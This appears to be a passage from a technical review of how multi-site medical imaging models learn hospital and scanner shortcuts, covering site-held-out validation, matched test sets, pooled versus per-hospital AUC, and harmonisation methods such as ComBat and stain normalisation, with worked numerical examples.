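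*A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) describes the same procedure for 13 CT scanners. Researchers hold out one scanner for testing and train on one of the others, then on two, and so on up to twelve, choosing scanners from different manufacturers where possible. The results would indicate how many scanners a training set needs before adding more stops helping.

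Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, tested whether holding out whole sources predicts performance at a new source better than using random folds. They used 103,438 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from five sources and treated each source in turn as the new hospital. They estimated a classifier's AUC from the other four sources, once with random folds that mixed them and once by leaving out one source at a time. They then compared both estimates with the classifier's AUC on the fifth source.

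| Classifier | Average error of the estimate, random folds | Average error, one source left out |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | −0.006 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | Less than +0.001 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +0.068 | +0.004 |

Random folds overestimated the AUC for all four classifiers. Leaving out whole sources gave nearly correct estimates on average, but the estimate for an individual source could be far off. With the residual network, the errors from leaving out sources had a standard deviation of 0.137, compared with 0.113 for random folds. Five sources are too few to measure either figure well, and results from electrocardiograms may not hold for images.

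### Choosing settings, and keeping one hospital back

Besides choosing training data, developers choose many settings, such as how long to train and how strongly to apply a correction. If they try ten settings and keep the one that does best at hospital F, the result at F is too optimistic, because they chose the setting partly for how well it suits F.

Choosing a setting on new patients from the training hospitals causes a different problem, because recognising the hospital helps with those patients too. The setting that best exploits the shortcut may therefore score highest. It is safest for developers to choose the setting on a hospital they use for neither training nor testing. With hospitals A to F, they could train on A to D, choose the setting on E and test on F.

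A nested version uses the data more fully. The developers set F aside and run leave-one-site-out validation on A to E for each of the ten settings. They pick the setting with the best average, retrain on all five hospitals and test once on F. They then repeat this with each of the other hospitals in F's place. Each round takes 5 × 10 + 1 = 51 training runs, so all six rounds take 306. Any step that learns from data, including calculating an average brightness to normalise images, also has to leave out the test hospital.

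Even then, a team that changes its method after a poor result and runs everything again has let all six hospitals influence the design. So it's worth keeping a seventh hospital's data unused until the model and its decision threshold are final, then testing on it once.

### Pooled and per-hospital AUC

An AUC calculated for patients pooled from several hospitals can be higher than the AUC at every one of those hospitals. In the pneumonia study, the jointly trained network had a pooled AUC of 0.931 but only 0.805 and 0.733 at the two hospitals.

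The reason is that the pooled AUC also compares patients from different hospitals. Let *a*ᵢ be the share of all ill patients who come from hospital *i*, and *b*ⱼ the share of all healthy patients who come from hospital *j*. Let *A*ᵢⱼ be the probability that the model scores a random ill patient from *i* above a random healthy patient from *j*. Then

pooled AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ *b*ⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ.

Only the terms with *i* = *j* measure how well the model separates ill from healthy patients in the same hospital.

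In the invented example from earlier, hospital A has 400 cases of pneumonia among 1,000 patients and hospital B has 100 among 1,000. Of all pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, 44% come from the same hospital, 48% have the ill patient from A and the healthy one from B, and 8% have the reverse. If a model has an AUC of 0.75 within each hospital and scores every image from A above every image from B, its pooled AUC is 0.44 × 0.75 + 0.48 = 0.81.

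The pooled AUC can also be too low. If B's scanner pushes all of B's scores above A's, the same model has a pooled AUC of 0.44 × 0.75 + 0.08 = 0.41, which is worse than guessing, even though it ranks patients within each hospital as well as before. Researchers should therefore report both pooled and per-hospital AUCs. The per-hospital AUCs measure diagnosis without help from hospital identity, and a large gap between them and the pooled AUC, in either direction, means that scores differ between hospitals in a way that matters for a shared threshold.

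Pooling scores across hospitals needs extra care after leave-one-site-out validation, because each hospital's scores come from a different model and may be on a different scale. *The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI May Be Inflated* (2026) discusses a similar problem in an attempt to predict how much people moved during brain scans at 19 sites. Typical movement may differ between sites, so a poor pooled result is evidence against a single formula that works at every site, but it doesn't prove that the relationship is absent within each site.

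### How little five hospitals show

Suppose leave-one-site-out validation at five hospitals gives AUCs of 0.86, 0.84, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.65. The mean is 0.79 and the standard deviation is 0.083, so the standard error of the mean is 0.083/√5 = 0.037. If we roughly treat the hospitals' AUCs as random draws from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the mean is about 0.69 to 0.89, using the *t* distribution's multiplier of 2.78 for five values.

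That interval is for the average AUC over many hospitals. The AUC at a sixth hospital would also vary around that average, so its standard error is larger, at 0.083 × √(1 + 1/5) = 0.091. The interval for that hospital runs from about 0.54, which is close to chance, to 1, where it is cut off because that is the highest possible AUC.

Testing at 20 hospitals with the same mean and spread would narrow the interval for the mean to about 0.75 to 0.83, but the interval for a new hospital would still be about 0.61 to 0.97. Most of that width comes from differences between hospitals, which further testing doesn't remove. To narrow it, researchers would have to find out what went wrong at the hospital that scored 0.65.

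A low AUC at one hospital may be due to chance. If the hospital had only 10 ill and 100 healthy patients and the model's true AUC there was 0.79, the standard error would be about 0.09, and a result of 0.65 would not be very surprising. *Multimodal Connectome Fusion via Cross-Attention for Autism Spectrum Disorder Classification* (2026) tested a brain scan classifier on each of 17 sites in turn and found that performance varied noticeably, particularly at small sites. It attributes this variation to both small samples and differences between the sites.

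The intervals above are probably too narrow. Any two of the five models were trained on mostly the same hospitals, so their results are not independent. The hospitals that share data are also rarely a random sample of all hospitals.

### Keeping hospitals whole in The Cancer Genome Atlas

Howard and colleagues measured how much a split by hospital changes results on tumour slides. A network could identify which hospital had submitted a slide, with an AUC of at least 0.964. Stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of all slides towards a common standard, lowered the AUC, but the average stayed above 0.85 for every cancer and every method they tried.

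A simulation suggests that a small colour difference is enough for a network to tell groups of slides apart. The researchers took slides from 69 patients at one hospital and raised the hue, saturation and brightness of 23 of them by up to 5%. A network identified the altered slides with an AUC of 1.00, and still reached at least 0.934 after normalisation.

Leave-one-site-out validation would be awkward with this archive because many hospitals submitted few slides and some have hardly any patients with a given outcome. Howard and colleagues instead assigned each hospital entirely to one of three groups, or folds, then trained on two folds and tested on the third. They call this *preserved-site cross-validation*.

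A random assignment of hospitals could put most of the patients with some mutation into one fold. To prevent this, the researchers looked for the assignment that comes closest to equal numbers. Let *n*ₛ,f be the number of patients at site *s* with outcome *f*, and *N*f the total with that outcome. Let *m*ₛ,c be 1 if site *s* is in fold *c* and 0 otherwise. With *k* folds, an optimisation program minimises

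error = Σf Σc (Σₛ *m*ₛ,c *n*ₛ,f − *N*f/*k*)²,

under the condition that every site is in exactly one fold.

Suppose four hospitals with 100 patients each are divided into two folds, and 40, 10, 30 and 20 of their patients have the mutation. Ideally, each fold would have 50 patients with the mutation and 150 without it. Pairing the hospitals with 40 and 30 puts 70 patients with the mutation in one fold and 30 in the other, which gives an error of 4 × 20² = 1,600. Pairing 40 with 20 gives an error of 400. Pairing 40 with 10 gives an error of zero, so the program would choose that pairing.

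In the real data, perfect balance was possible for 32 of 58 outcomes. Seven had serious imbalances, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals contributed. For one of these outcomes, a single fold held more than three quarters of the patients, because one organisation supplied most of the slides with a known result.

The researchers trained networks to predict each of the 58 outcomes under both kinds of split. The AUC fell by an average of 0.069 when they kept all of a hospital's data on the same side of the split, and the changes ranged from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. Of the 56 outcomes that a network could predict under the ordinary split, 51 had a lower AUC under the hospital split, and the networks could no longer predict 20. The table gives some of the larger changes.

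| Outcome | Hospitals in both training and test | Hospitals kept whole |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three-year survival without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous tumour type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

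Performance mostly held steady for outcomes that pathologists can see in the tissue. It didn't change for tumour grade in head and neck cancer, and it fell very little for distinguishing two common types of breast cancer. Some mutations also remained detectable, including BRAF in colorectal cancer. This pattern fits a hospital shortcut, since a network would rely less on hospital identity when the tissue itself contains a clear sign of the outcome.

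Howard and colleagues looked for more direct evidence at the University of Chicago, the only hospital where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Under the ordinary split, networks more often misclassified that hospital's patients of European ancestry as having African ancestry. But there were only three such patients, and the researchers tested the difference on 2,206 small tiles from the slides of 20 patients, where tiles from the same patient are not independent evidence.

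The fall of 0.069 reflects more than the shortcut. Under the preserved-site split, networks train on less varied slides from fewer hospitals and are then tested on unfamiliar stains. For rare mutations, chance alone can change the AUC substantially. Howard and colleagues also point out that a real biological association disappears from the results if it exists at only one hospital. The preserved-site AUC is still the better estimate of how a model will do at a new hospital, whatever the cause of the drop.

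Researchers who use this method should first merge duplicate hospital codes, such as Henry Ford's two, or the same hospital could end up in both the training and test sets.

### Matching the patients in the test set

Splitting test data by site requires data from several sites. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) worked within one hospital system, Mount Sinai in New York, and instead changed which patients they tested on.

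The researchers collected 23,602 hip radiographs from 9,024 patients, and 779 of the radiographs (3%) showed a fracture. A network pretrained on everyday photographs turned each image into 2,048 features. The researchers reduced these to ten numbers with principal component analysis and fitted a logistic regression to them. They used about three quarters of the images for training and the rest for testing, with no patient's images in both sets.

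Besides fracture, the researchers predicted five patient traits (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 facts about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. All 20 were predictable to some degree. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for the manufacturer, 0.79 for priority and 0.78 for fracture. The AUC for scanner model is for distinguishing the two most common models, because the researchers reduced every variable to two values for this test.

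A model given only hospital facts, and no image, predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89. Adding the image did not improve its predictions.

To find out what the image model relied on, Badgeley and colleagues built test sets in which those facts no longer predicted fracture. They kept all 207 fracture images from the test data and selected about one fracture-free image for each. In one version they selected at random, and in the others they chose the most similar patient, as measured by Gower's distance.

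Gower's distance compares two patients on one variable at a time and averages the results. For a category such as the scanner, the distance is 0 if the patients match and 1 if they don't. For a number such as age, it is the difference divided by the range in the data. Suppose patients are matched on age, sex, whether they fell and scanner, and that ages in the data span 80 years. An 80-year-old woman with a fracture had a fall and was scanned on machine X. A 70-year-old woman without a fracture who also fell and was scanned on X differs from her on only one of the four variables, age, so the distance is (10/80)/4, or about 0.03. An 80-year-old woman without a fracture who fell but was scanned on machine Y has a distance of 1/4, or 0.25. The procedure picks the 70-year-old, removes her from the pool and goes on to the next patient with a fracture.

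The study's preprint, *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018), also gives the numbers of correct and false alarms in each test set.

| Fracture-free images in the test set | Total images | AUC (95% interval) | Fractures detected | False alarms among fracture-free images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,970 | 0.78 (0.74 to 0.81) | 74% | 26% |
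| Random selection | 416 | 0.77 (0.73 to 0.82) | 75% | 23% |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.81) | 78% | 34% |
| Matched on all patient traits | 416 | 0.67 (0.62 to 0.72) | 75% | 45% |
| Matched on patient traits and hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 (0.46 to 0.58) | 74% | 63% |

The random selection is a control that rules out the smaller test set as the cause of the fall. The fracture images are the same in every row, so the share of fractures detected barely changes. Only the fracture-free patients differ. The more their records resemble those of the fracture patients, the more often the model classifies them as having fractures, until it can no longer distinguish the two groups.

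Matching on age and sex alone would have missed the problem. It's hard to say how much of the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 came from hospital variables and how much from patient traits. Matching on symptoms also made the odds of fracture equal on the two most common scanners, so part of the drop may be a scanner effect.

Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the model predicted fracture indirectly, through these other variables. Their reading is convincing for this model, though matching may exaggerate the effect.

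A doctor who strongly suspects a fracture may mark the order as a priority, so matching on priority selects healthy patients who looked as if they might have one, and they are a harder comparison than healthy patients in general. But a model that could detect fractures should still have kept some of its ability after matching, and the upper end of the interval is only 0.58.

The matching was imperfect because the department was missing for about a third of the images. The procedure treated "missing" as a separate category, so two patients from different departments could count as a match.

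The model was also weak, so the result provides little evidence of how a better one would behave. It used the whole radiograph, shrunk to 299 × 299 pixels, which may blur a thin fracture line. It learned from only 572 fracture images, with labels that software had extracted from written reports. The ten numbers it received for each image largely reflected differences between machines, since the scanner model was the best predictor of eight of them.

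### A stronger fracture model under the same test

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching with a model from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, which had an AUC of 0.99 on both the random and the fully matched test sets. Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2017) had trained the model in *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks*, using 45,492 images, about 12% of them from patients with fractures. One network located the hip joint and cropped the image to it at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, which also removed most of the border, where markers and text tend to appear. A radiologist had corrected doubtful labels, and Gale and colleagues estimated that more than 99.9% of the labels were correct.

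Any of these differences could explain why the model still performed well, and no experiment has separated their effects. The test was also easier to pass because the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, and these had weaker links with fracture. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, note that the dataset did not include the exact scanner models, so matching could not rule out a scanner shortcut.

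Their own test at another hospital is better evidence. Without retraining, the model reached an AUC of 0.980 (95% interval 0.931 to 1.000) on 81 hip images from Stanford. A model that depended mainly on Adelaide's scanners would be unlikely to score that high.

But the threshold chosen in Adelaide did not transfer to Stanford, where the model detected only 75% of fractures (30 of 40), compared with 95.5% in Adelaide. To get back above 95%, the researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001, which reduced the share of fracture-free images the model correctly cleared from 100% to 87.8%. They judged that the original threshold would make the system clinically unusable at Stanford. AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so even a per-hospital AUC doesn't measure this drop in detection. Researchers should also report the detection and false-alarm rates at each held-out hospital,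 using a threshold they fixed beforehand.

### Problems these tests can miss

Splitting training and test data by site doesn't expose a shortcut that exists at every hospital, such as the marks a portable machine leaves on its images. Matching ill and healthy patients on the type of machine would expose that shortcut, provided someone recorded the type.

However, matching on many variables can leave few patients. At Mount Sinai, the fully matched set covered 186 patients and six scanners, down from 2,256 patients and eleven scanners in the full test data. Rarer diseases would leave far fewer. With 20 ill and 20 healthy patients, a classifier that guesses at random gets an AUC between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of tests, so a fall from 0.78 to 0.65 after matching would mean very little.

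Neither method can correct labels that mean different things at different hospitals. In Leinonen and colleagues' data, one source used a different coding system from the other four and had no separate code for a normal heart rhythm in recordings with some other abnormality. The researchers had to infer that label from the other diagnoses with a statistical model. If a classifier disagrees with such labels at a held-out hospital, its AUC falls even when its answers are medically right. Its AUC can also rise when its answers are wrong, if the training and held-out hospitals share a labelling mistake that the model has learned.

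### How often researchers test by site

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues cite a 2019 review in which around a third of studies had tested a model in a new environment. Recent evidence is thinner. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* describes dental studies with genuinely external data as still relatively few in 2026, but this is a judgement about one field, not a count. Leave-one-site-out validation is in use where researchers have shared scans from many centres, as in the autism studies with 17 and 19 sites. In pathology, however, Howard and colleagues found several studies that had trained and tested on The Cancer Genome Atlas with no outside data.

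## Harmonising measurements and images across scanners

A model may fail at a held-out hospital because that hospital's scanner gives different readings for the same anatomy. Harmonisation is meant to remove these differences before training, either from measurements, such as the thickness of the cortex in each brain region, or from the images.

### How ComBat adjusts a measurement

ComBat is among the most widely used methods for harmonising tables of brain measurements, according to *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning* (Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues, 2024). It comes from genetics, where laboratories measure the activity of thousands of genes in batches of samples, and the measurements vary between batches for technical reasons. Johnson, Rabinovic and Li (2007) introduced it in *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray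 Data*. They designed it for small batches, because earlier methods often needed more than 25 samples per batch. In imaging, a batch is a site or a scanner.

For one measurement, such as the thickness of one region, ComBat models the value for person *j* at site *i* as

*y*ᵢⱼ = *α* + *X*ᵢⱼ*β* + *γ*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ*ε*ᵢⱼ.

Here *α* is the overall mean, *X*ᵢⱼ holds the person's characteristics (age, sex and sometimes diagnosis), and *β* holds their effects. The site adds a shift, *γ*ᵢ, and scales the remaining variation between people, *ε*ᵢⱼ, by a factor *δ*ᵢ. Every measurement has its own values of *α*, *β*, *γ* and *δ*.

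After estimating these quantities, ComBat subtracts the mean, the effects of the characteristics and the site shift, divides what remains by the site scaling, and adds the mean and the characteristics back:

harmonised *y* = (*y*ᵢⱼ − *α* − *X*ᵢⱼ*β* − *γ*ᵢ)/*δ*ᵢ + *α* + *X*ᵢⱼ*β*.

With only a few people at a site, the estimated shift for any one region is unreliable. ComBat therefore pulls it towards the site's average shift across all regions, a technique called empirical Bayes shrinkage. The adjusted shift is *w* × (the region's own estimate) + (1 − *w*) × (the site's average), where

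*w* = *nτ*²/(*nτ*² + *σ*²).

In this formula, *n* is the number of people at the site, *τ* is the standard deviation of the shifts across regions, and *σ* is the standard deviation between people. Suppose measurements of one region seem to be 0.30 mm too high at a site where the average shift is 0.10 mm, with *τ* = 0.1 mm and *σ* = 0.2 mm. With five people, *w* is 0.56 and ComBat uses a shift of 0.21 mm. With 100 people, *w* is 0.96 and the shift is 0.29 mm. ComBat shrinks the scaling factors in a similar way.

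### Results on cortical thickness

Fortin, Cullen and colleagues (2018), in *Harmonization of cortical thickness measurements across scanners and sites*, applied ComBat to the thickness of 98 brain regions in two studies of depression. The first covered 187 people at four sites, and the second 236 people on seven scanners at two universities. They compared ComBat with two simpler regressions, one that subtracts each site's average difference and one that first accounts for participants' characteristics. To see how much site information remained, they trained a classifier to identify the site or scanner from the thickness values.

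| Correction | Site identified, first study | Scanner identified, second study | Variation in thickness explained by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 67.7% | 23% |
| Regression on site alone | 40.5% | 43.4% | 26% |
| Regression on site and characteristics | 38.7% | 44.4% | 33% |
| ComBat | 36.3% | 41.0% | 33% |

In the first study, guessing would have been right 36.9% of the time, so after ComBat this classifier could no longer identify the site. Before ComBat, it had identified the site 76.6% of the time, even though the four sites had coordinated their scan settings in advance. In the second study, always naming the most common scanner would have been right for 33% of people, so an accuracy of 41.0% suggests that some information about the scanner remained. Part of that information could reflect real differences between the patients, which ComBat is supposed to keep.

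The second regression strengthened the link with age as much as ComBat did, so the improvement came from accounting for age rather than from ComBat's extra steps. Unlike either regression, ComBat also equalised the spread of values between sites.

### When one site has most of the patients

A hypothetical example shows why the characteristics matter. Sites A and B scan the same number of people, but patients make up 10% of the people at A and 90% at B. The disease thins the cortex by 0.20 mm, and B's scanner overestimates its thickness by 0.10 mm.

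| Site | Healthy people | Patients | Site average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.50 mm | 2.30 mm | 2.48 mm |
| B | 2.60 mm | 2.40 mm | 2.42 mm |

Without adjustment, the average patient measures 0.1 × 2.30 + 0.9 × 2.40 = 2.39 mm, and the average healthy person measures 0.9 × 2.50 + 0.1 × 2.60 = 2.51 mm. The apparent effect of the disease is −0.12 mm, because most patients were scanned on the scanner that gives higher measurements.

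Equalising the two site averages makes this worse. B has the lower average even though its scanner reads high, so the correction adds 0.03 mm to B's values and subtracts 0.03 mm from A's. The scanner difference grows from 0.10 to 0.16 mm, and the apparent effect of the disease shrinks to −0.07 mm.

A model that includes diagnosis compares the scanners separately among patients and among healthy people. B reads 0.10 mm higher in both groups, so the model subtracts 0.10 mm from B's values and recovers the true effect of −0.20 mm.

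For two sites of equal size where the shares of patients are *p* and 1 − *p*, equalising the averages leaves a fraction 4*p*(1 − *p*) of the true effect. That is 36% in this example, 84% if the shares are 30% and 70%, and 100% if both are 50%. If all the patients are at one site, none of the effect is left, and including diagnosis in the harmonisation can't help. Sites often have uneven shares of patients. In Fortin and colleagues' second study, the share of people with depression ranged from 13% on one scanner to 100% on two others.

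### How preserving the diagnosis leaks it

ComBat's formula needs *X* for every person it adjusts. If *X* includes the diagnosis, researchers have to enter the diagnosis of a test patient before the classifier predicts it. Rearranging the formula shows what this does:

harmonised *y* = (*y*ᵢⱼ − *γ*ᵢ)/*δ*ᵢ + (*α* + *X*ᵢⱼ*β*)(1 − 1/*δ*ᵢ).

The diagnosis changes the adjusted measurement unless the site scaling *δ*ᵢ is exactly 1, which makes the last term zero. Suppose B's scanner also doubles the spread, so *δ* = 2, and a new person at B measures 2.50 mm. Subtracting the shift gives 2.40 mm. If a researcher enters "healthy", ComBat moves the value halfway to the healthy average of 2.50 mm, giving 2.45 mm. If the researcher enters "patient", ComBat moves it halfway to the patient average of 2.30 mm, giving 2.35 mm. The same scan produces two different values, and a classifier given dozens of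 such measurements may be able to infer which diagnosis the researcher entered.

Harmonising the whole dataset before dividing it into training and test sets also leaks information, because the correction then depends partly on the test patients' data. Brainder (2026), a blog on brain-imaging methods, provides code that estimates ComBat's parameters on the training data and applies them unchanged to the test data. It advises preserving characteristics such as age and sex, but not the outcome to be predicted. *Early detection of Alzheimer’s disease via multimodal MRI and machine learning* (2026) also fits ComBat on training data only.

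Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, measured how these choices affect a model's results. In one experiment, they predicted age from brain scans in four collections, selecting people so that each collection covered a different age range (19 to 26, 27 to 40, 41 to 60, and 61 to 79). In another, they classified people at two sites as either healthy or having dementia or mild cognitive impairment. One site had 100 patients and 10 healthy people, and the other had 10 patients and 100 healthy people. They repeated both tasks with data in which age or diagnosis was unrelated to site.

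| Procedure | Age error in years, uneven sites | Age error in years, even sites | Dementia AUC, uneven sites | Dementia AUC, even sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harmonisation | 6.20 | 6.31 | 0.813 | 0.709 |
| Harmonise everyone before the split | 3.82 | 6.03 | 0.839 | 0.712 |
| Fit on training data, enter the true test answers | 4.28 | 6.15 | 0.838 | 0.710 |
| Fit on training data, leave the answer out | 15.93 | 6.04 | 0.638 | 0.710 |
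| PrettYharmonize | 4.12 | 6.31 | 0.843 | 0.709 |

At uneven sites, the two procedures that leaked the answer looked better than no harmonisation. Leaving the answer out avoided the leak but removed most of the useful signal. For age, the model predicted roughly the average age for everyone. At even sites, leaving the answer out did no harm, but no form of harmonisation helped much.

### PrettYharmonize and other ways around the leak

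Nieto and colleagues' own method, PrettYharmonize, harmonises each test patient under every possible answer. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it works in these steps:

1. Fit the harmonisation on part of the training data, preserving diagnosis, and train a classifier on the harmonised values.
2. Take training patients who were left out of that step. Harmonise each one twice, once as if healthy and once as if ill, and record the classifier's score for both versions.
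3. Train a second model to predict the true diagnosis from the two scores.
4. Do the same two harmonisations for a test patient and give the two scores to the second model.

PrettYharmonize does not need the test patient's diagnosis. Nieto and colleagues tested it on simulated brain measurements from eight sites. In four datasets, only site effects were related to the outcome, so a good method should have done no better than chance, a balanced accuracy of 50%. A baseline classifier without harmonisation reached 75% to 83%, and PrettYharmonize reached 52% to 59%. In four other datasets, which had a real signal and no site effect, PrettYharmonize kept nearly all of the baseline's accuracy. Hospital data usually contain both a real signal and a site effect, but none of the eight datasets did.

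The results on real scans are harder to interpret. In the tests with uneven sites, the test people came from the same sites as the training people, with the same imbalance, so a model could score better by recognising the site. Judging by the spread of ages in each collection, a model that recognised the collection and always predicted that collection's average age would be wrong by only about 3.5 years, compared with 4.12 for PrettYharmonize. In the dementia experiment, a model that knew only the site would have an AUC of 0.91. PrettYharmonize avoids the leak, but we can't tell from these scores whether it also avoids the site shortcut. A fairer test would be to train it on uneven sites and test it on new patients from the same sites, with equal shares of ill and healthy people at each.

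Another option is to estimate the site effects from healthy people alone. *Effect of data harmonization of multicentric dataset in ASD/TD classification* describes estimating the correction from participants without autism and then applying it to everyone. In the invented example, healthy people measure 2.50 mm at A and 2.60 mm at B, so the correction would be exactly right. Every site needs enough healthy people, and the scanner has to affect patients the same way it affects healthy people. The correction must also be fitted only to healthy people in the training set, or the procedure would use test diagnoses again.

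The rearranged formula suggests an even simpler option. Researchers could include diagnosis when estimating the site shifts on the training data, then subtract the shift from each test patient's values without rescaling them. The subtraction doesn't require the test patient's diagnosis. It leaves differences in spread uncorrected, although in Fortin and colleagues' studies a regression of this kind came close to ComBat on both site removal and age. Nieto and colleagues didn't test this option.

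### A hospital that was absent from training

ComBat has no shift or scaling for a hospital that contributed no training data. Brainder points out that its code therefore doesn't work with leave-one-site-out validation.

Researchers need a calibration sample from a new hospital to adjust its data. *A generalizable normative deep autoencoder for brain morphological anomaly detection* uses M-ComBat, a version of ComBat that aligns new sites with a fixed reference instead of the average of all sites. The reference in that study is the training set, so the trained model can stay unchanged. *Comparison of different approaches to manage multi-site magnetic resonance spectroscopy clinical data* notes that in ordinary use of ComBat, adding new data means harmonising the full dataset again.

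The calibration sample should resemble the people in the reference data. Suppose a new hospital's scanner is perfectly accurate, but 90% of its sample has a disease that thins the cortex by 0.20 mm, compared with 50% in the training data. The new hospital's average cortical thickness will be 0.08 mm lower. A correction that ignores diagnosis would add 0.08 mm to every scan and make all of the hospital's patients look healthier than they are.

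The precision of the estimated scanner shift also depends on sample size. If healthy people differ from one another by a standard deviation of 0.20 mm, the average of 25 people has a standard error of 0.04 mm, which is 40% of a 0.10 mm scanner shift. With 100 people, the standard error is 0.02 mm. A hospital can calculate these averages without sharing images, but it can't use this method to harmonise its first patient's scan.

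If researchers calibrate at the held-out hospital, they should test on different patients and report the size of the calibration sample. The result then applies to hospitals that can collect a similar sample, not to hospitals that install the model and use it immediately.

### Curved age effects and related measurements

Standard ComBat assumes that a measurement changes linearly with age. If the cortex thins quickly in adolescence and more slowly later, a straight line fits badly. When one site scans mostly teenagers and another mostly older adults, ComBat can treat part of that misfit as a scanner effect. ComBat-GAM replaces the straight line with a smooth curve. Sun, McLaughlin and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of methods to harmonize cortical thickness measurements*, compared ComBat-GAM with standard ComBat and with two mixed-effects models, which estimate site differences as part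 of the statistical analysis. One gives each site its own average, and the other also lets the effect of age differ between sites.

Fitting a curve for age still can't separate the effects of age from those of the scanner if the sites' age ranges don't overlap. ComBat's limits also haven't been tested in some kinds of imaging. Before *Empirical Assessment of the Assumptions of ComBat with Diffusion Tensor Imaging* (2024), nobody had evaluated how well it works with small cohorts and dissimilar sites in diffusion tensor imaging, a type of MRI that measures how water moves through the brain's white matter.

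Apart from the shrinkage, ComBat handles each measurement separately, so it doesn't correct differences between sites in how measurements vary together. Suppose two regions each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at both sites, but their correlation is 0.9 at site A and 0 at site B. The sites can't be told apart from either region alone. But the difference between the two regions has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) = 0.45 at A and √2 = 1.41 at B. A classifier that answers "A" whenever the two values are within 0.72 of each other will be right about 75% of the time.

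CovBat is a version of ComBat that addresses this problem. After the usual correction, it finds the main directions in which the measurements vary together and aligns the spread along those directions across sites. More complicated patterns can remain afterwards. A network's features are also a table of numbers, so researchers can apply these methods to them, with the same limitations.

### Adjusting brightness in whole images

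Many classifiers take the image itself, so correcting a table of measurements won't help them. The simplest image correction rescales the brightness of each scan so that its darkest point is 0 and its brightest is 1:

new value = (old value − minimum)/(maximum − minimum).

When a scan is rescaled by its darkest and brightest points, a single very bright point can change the scale of the whole scan. Even without such a point, matching the two extremes doesn't match the contrast between tissues, the noise or the sharpness. *A domain adaptation benchmark for T1-weighted brain magnetic resonance image segmentation* (Saat, Nogovitsyn and colleagues, 2022) used scans of 180 presumably healthy people, 60 for each of three scanner manufacturers. The distribution of brightness still differed between manufacturers after rescaling. A simple network could identify the manufacturer with 99.44% accuracy.

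The benchmark also tested ways of adapting a network to a new manufacturer's scans, such as retraining a few of its layers. The task was to outline the brain and its main tissues. No method was consistently best, so a developer who picks one from a published ranking should test it on their own data.

Researchers can also run ComBat on every point of a brain scan. *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models* reports that doing this with ComBat-GAM blurred the images, added artefacts and shifted the brightness of some tissues abnormally, and the researchers did not use the output for classification. These problems probably arose because the method treats each position as the same measurement in everyone, but near the folded surface of the brain, one position can contain grey matter in one person and fluid in another.

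### Stain normalisation in pathology

Reinhard's method of stain normalisation separates brightness from colour, then gives each channel the mean and standard deviation of a target image. Macenko's method estimates the colours of the two dyes, works out how much of each dye every pixel contains, and redraws the image with the target's dye colours.

Both can remove biological differences as well as staining differences. Tumours often have densely packed cell nuclei, which hematoxylin stains purple. If a small image consists mostly of tumour, giving it the same average colour as ordinary tissue makes it look less like a tumour. The correction in the cortex example also removed a biological difference when it equalised site averages and ignored diagnosis.

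Howard and colleagues found that networks could still identify the hospital after stain normalisation. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) asked whether the same is true of features from nine pathology foundation models. They used lung cancer slides from five sources and lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals, and split the data by patient.

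Both normalisation methods made the source harder to identify. But for most models, a linear probe still identified it more than 80% of the time among five sources, compared with about 20% by guessing, and more than 97% of the time between two. Normalisation had more effect on simpler classifiers that compare distances between features. Kömen and colleagues infer that it removes the most prominent part of the signature and leaves subtler parts that a probe can still find. Some of what remains could be biological, since disease stage varied somewhat between the five sources.

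They also tested whether normalisation stops a classifier from using the hospital as a shortcut. They trained classifiers to recognise tumour tissue on 15,000 tumour images and 15,000 normal images from the two Dutch hospitals. The first hospital supplied 50%, 67%, 83% or 100% of the tumour images, and the second supplied the same share of the normal images. In the test set, all the tumour images came from the second hospital and all the normal images from the first, so a classifier that relied on the hospital would usually be wrong.

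Accuracy was above 90% with balanced training data, but fell below the 50% expected from guessing when hospital and diagnosis matched completely in training. Normalisation improved the results with uneven training data, but accuracy was still far below the balanced result at an 83% match, and still worse than guessing at a 100% match. This shows that classifiers could still exploit the hospital after normalisation, and that balancing the training data helped much more. The test was deliberately extreme and used only 14 slides from each hospital, so it doesn't predict how much accuracy an ordinary model would lose.

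### Translating images between scanners

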